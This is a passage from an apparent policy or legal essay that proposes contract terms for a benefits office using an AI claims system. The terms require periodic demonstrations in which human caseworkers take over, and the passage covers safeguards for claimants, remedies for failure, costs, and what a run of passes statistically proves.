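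Under term 9, a new model doesn't require a new demonstration if it produces the same files and list of steps, though the office can check a sample of them in an afternoon. The DWP contract also requires the vendor to review its continuity plan at least every six months. The office could use a similar review to check its own staff list between demonstrations.

### Protecting claimants and their data

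> 10. During a demonstration, the AI system continues to decide ordinary claims. It also prepares decisions on urgent claims, but the caseworkers can't see those decisions. If the caseworkers haven't decided an urgent claim by the end of the day, the office issues the prepared decision.
> 11. Before the AI system resumes work on urgent claims, the vendor must load the caseworkers' decisions into it.
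> 12. The vendor may use real claims in a test only with the office's approval, and must delete its copies afterward. The observer reports to both parties within 20 working days.

A demonstration could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the office switched the AI off completely for three days, 5,100 ordinary claims would pile up, and the AI would need about ten working days to clear them once it was switched back on. Under term 10, processing of ordinary claims continues throughout the demonstration, and urgent claimants whose cases the caseworkers don't get to still receive an answer the same day.

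This protection makes the exercise less realistic. Ordinary claimants won't phone to ask where their money is, and the office won't learn whether the stop function works on the whole service, though it can test a complete stop on a copy of the system. The office also shouldn't rely on prepared decisions if it suspects that the AI is making unlawful ones, so it should rehearse that situation with old claims instead.

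The first demonstration is the safest, because the office still employs the other 85 caseworkers, who can decide anything the 15 miss.

Term 11 covers the return to normal service. If the AI has no record that a caseworker paid a claimant on Tuesday, it may pay her again on Thursday. The DWP contract requires the continuity plan to cover the return to normal service and the recovery of data from the period of disruption. An observer could check 50 of the caseworkers' decisions a week later to see whether the AI had recorded them correctly.

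Demonstrations also create a security risk because they leave the office with an extra copy of sensitive files, new logins, and more people who know how to stop the service. A criminal who learned the date could phone caseworkers and pretend to be one of the vendor's engineers. The office can reduce these risks by keeping the files on its own computers, making the logins expire after three days, and requiring two people to confirm an order to stop. The UK government's template already requires vendors to get approval before they test with live data, and to destroy or return the copies if the buyer asks.

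The European Commission's clauses let a public body publish the conclusions of its audits. The benefits office could likewise publish how many claims its caseworkers decided, without describing how they logged in.

### A pass and a failure

Suppose the office orders a demonstration at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The vendor hands over the files by 9, and a caseworker makes the first decision at 11:15. All 15 caseworkers are present and each decides 20 urgent claims a day, so together they decide 300 a day, or 900 over three days. The observer finds six errors in the 100 decisions rechecked, and the office passes.

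It passes with no margin, because one absence would have reduced the daily total to 280. If each caseworker has a one in ten chance of being away on a given day, independently of the others, all 15 are present on only about one day in five. With five equally capable people on the standby list, at least 15 of the 20 are available on about 99% of days.

Now suppose each caseworker decides only 15 claims a day. The team decides 225 claims a day and misses 75, so it misses 225 over the three days. During the demonstration, those claimants receive the AI's prepared decisions. After a real failure lasting four weeks, 1,500 urgent claims would be waiting.

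The observer then has to find out why the caseworkers were slow, for example by timing them on the vendor's files and on orderly ones.

| What the observer finds | Who must fix it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide 20 claims each from orderly files, but 15 from the vendor's | Vendor | Reorganize the files and complete the list of steps |
| They decide 15 from either | Office | More practice, or five more people |
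| The vendor didn't activate their logins | Vendor | Activate them and test them monthly |
| The office's network blocks the files | Office | Change the network settings |
| Caseworkers had to wait for legal power to decide claims | Office | Give them that power in advance |
| The contract makes the vendor's staff the fallback, and they are too slow | Vendor | Train or hire staff |

Often both parties will be at fault. Suppose each caseworker decides 15 claims a day from the vendor's files but could decide 18 from orderly ones. With orderly files, the team would have decided 270 claims a day, still 30 short of the target, and the office has to make up that difference. The vendor's poor files account for the other 45 of the 75 missing decisions, so the team will fail again unless both parties fix their part.

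### After a failure

> 13. Each party pays its own costs for the yearly demonstration. The party that causes a failure pays for the repeat, and if both cause it, they share the cost in proportion.
> 14. Each party must fix the causes it controls within 30 working days, and the office then repeats the demonstration.
> 15. If the vendor causes a failure, the office may refuse to accept the service or, after acceptance, withhold 10% of the monthly charge until the vendor's part passes. After any failure, the AI system may not take on new kinds of claims until a demonstration succeeds. If the vendor causes three failures in a row, the office may end the contract.

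In the example of shared fault, the vendor would pay 60% of the cost of repeating the test and the office 40%. Existing contracts mostly cover the vendor's mistakes. For example, DWP can recover the reasonable extra cost of repeating a test that the vendor failed. But the UK government's *Core Terms* (2025) include a clause headed "Authority Cause", which relieves a vendor when the buyer is responsible for a failure. The office could use that principle to reassure vendors that they won't pay for its shortage of caseworkers.

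Refusing acceptance is the easiest remedy to use, because the office doesn't yet depend on the AI. DWP must withhold its certificate for a project milestone if a test reveals a serious problem, such as lost data or a fault with no practical workaround. The vendor doesn't get its milestone payment without the certificate. A handover list that omits half-finished payments would probably be serious enough, but dates in the wrong format would not.

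The clause should allow some flexibility for smaller faults. Under the UK government's template, a vendor passes a test only if there are no issues, but DWP can issue a conditional certificate while the vendor fixes minor ones. The benefits office could do the same if its team decided only 297 claims on one of the three days.

A cure period gives the vendor time to fix a fault before it faces a heavier penalty. Under the European Commission's clauses, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline in its audit report, and a vendor that misses it is automatically in default. Thirty working days should be enough to correct a list of claims. It may be too short for the office to hire and train five people, so the standby list should exist before the first demonstration.

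Withholding 10% of a £150,000 monthly charge costs the vendor £15,000 a month. If a repair costs £60,000, the vendor could save money by ignoring the fault for up to four months. If the office later returned the withheld money, the vendor would have even less reason to hurry, so the clause should let the office keep it. A court might refuse to enforce a much larger deduction. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a term is an unenforceable penalty if the burden it puts on the party in breach is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. The office has a strong interest in paying urgent claims, which should make a 10% deduction fairly easy to defend.

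The limit on further automation has no close equivalent in the procurement texts. The nearest parallel is the cap on seats for an airliner that fails its evacuation test. Limiting the AI to its existing work until the office's caseworkers pass the demonstration gives the vendor a commercial reason to help them. For example, a vendor that wants to sell the office an AI system for appeals might offer to help train them.

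The contract should include a remedy between a deduction and termination. NW Fire Control's *Deed of Contract for Mobilising System Solution* (2025) covers software for sending out fire engines in northwest England, and a buyer can't simply switch that software off in a dispute. Its remedies include a rectification plan, payments for delay, a remedial adviser (an outside expert who helps the vendor fix persistent failures) and step-in rights. The benefits office could send an adviser to a vendor that had failed twice, while it looked for a replacement in case of a third failure.

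### What the clause would cost

A caseworker costs the office about £218 a day, so a three-day demonstration with 15 caseworkers costs about £9,800. If an observer charges £4,000 and rechecking 100 decisions takes a caseworker five days, the total is about £15,000. That is less than 1% of the £2.28 million the office saves each year by using AI. The caseworkers also stop working on appeals for those three days, so some people wait longer for their appeals.

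Keeping staff on standby would cost more than the earlier estimate of £52,000 a year for monthly practice, which included five reservists but no pay for remaining available. On-call firefighters in the UK, most of whom have other jobs, have traditionally received a retainer of about a tenth of full-time pay, plus hourly pay for training and emergencies. At the same rate, each reservist would receive £4,800 a year, raising the total to £76,000. With ten reservists, to allow for some being unavailable, the total would be about £113,000, or 5% of the saving. A reservist who never has to leave work at ten minutes' notice might accept less than a firefighter.

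A small town that couldn't afford this could run a one-day demonstration with copies of old claims and test the vendor's part jointly with other buyers. The PRA accepts pooled audits of a shared supplier, as long as each firm works out what the findings mean for it.

The clause doesn't require the vendor to employ caseworkers, so a company of eight engineers can comply if its software stops on command and keeps good records. A company whose software can't do either may lose the contract, but the office has a good reason to avoid that company.

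### What a series of passes proves

Under British contracts, a successful test isn't a guarantee. In the UK government's template, testing the continuity plan doesn't relieve the vendor of any other obligation, and the Department for Work and Pensions can reject something it has already certified.

Suppose a team would fail a demonstration with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent demonstrations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

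95% upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Demonstrations, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53%, because a team that failed that often would still pass four in a row about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, but at one demonstration a year, the office would need 59 years of passes to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

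Demonstrations are much better at exposing a team that fails often than one that fails occasionally. A team that fails nine times out of ten has a one in 10,000 chance of passing four demonstrations in a row, and one that fails half the time has a 6% chance. But a team that fails one time in ten will pass all four about two-thirds of the time, and would pass even 12 in a row more than a quarter of the time.

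The formula also holds only if the demonstrations are independent and comparable. Three days in one week don't count as three demonstrations, because the same people are working with the same files. If half the caseworkers have left since last year, last year's pass is weak evidence that the present team would pass. Thirty offices could collect 60 results in two years, but a low failure rate across all of them could hide one office that would fail every time.

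The office can learn more by recording how many claims the caseworkers decide, not just whether they pass. If its 15 caseworkers each decide 24 urgent claims a day in the first year, 22 in the second and 20 in the third, they pass every time. At that rate, they would decide only 270 of the 300 daily claims in the fourth year, so the office has a year to arrange more practice or find more people.
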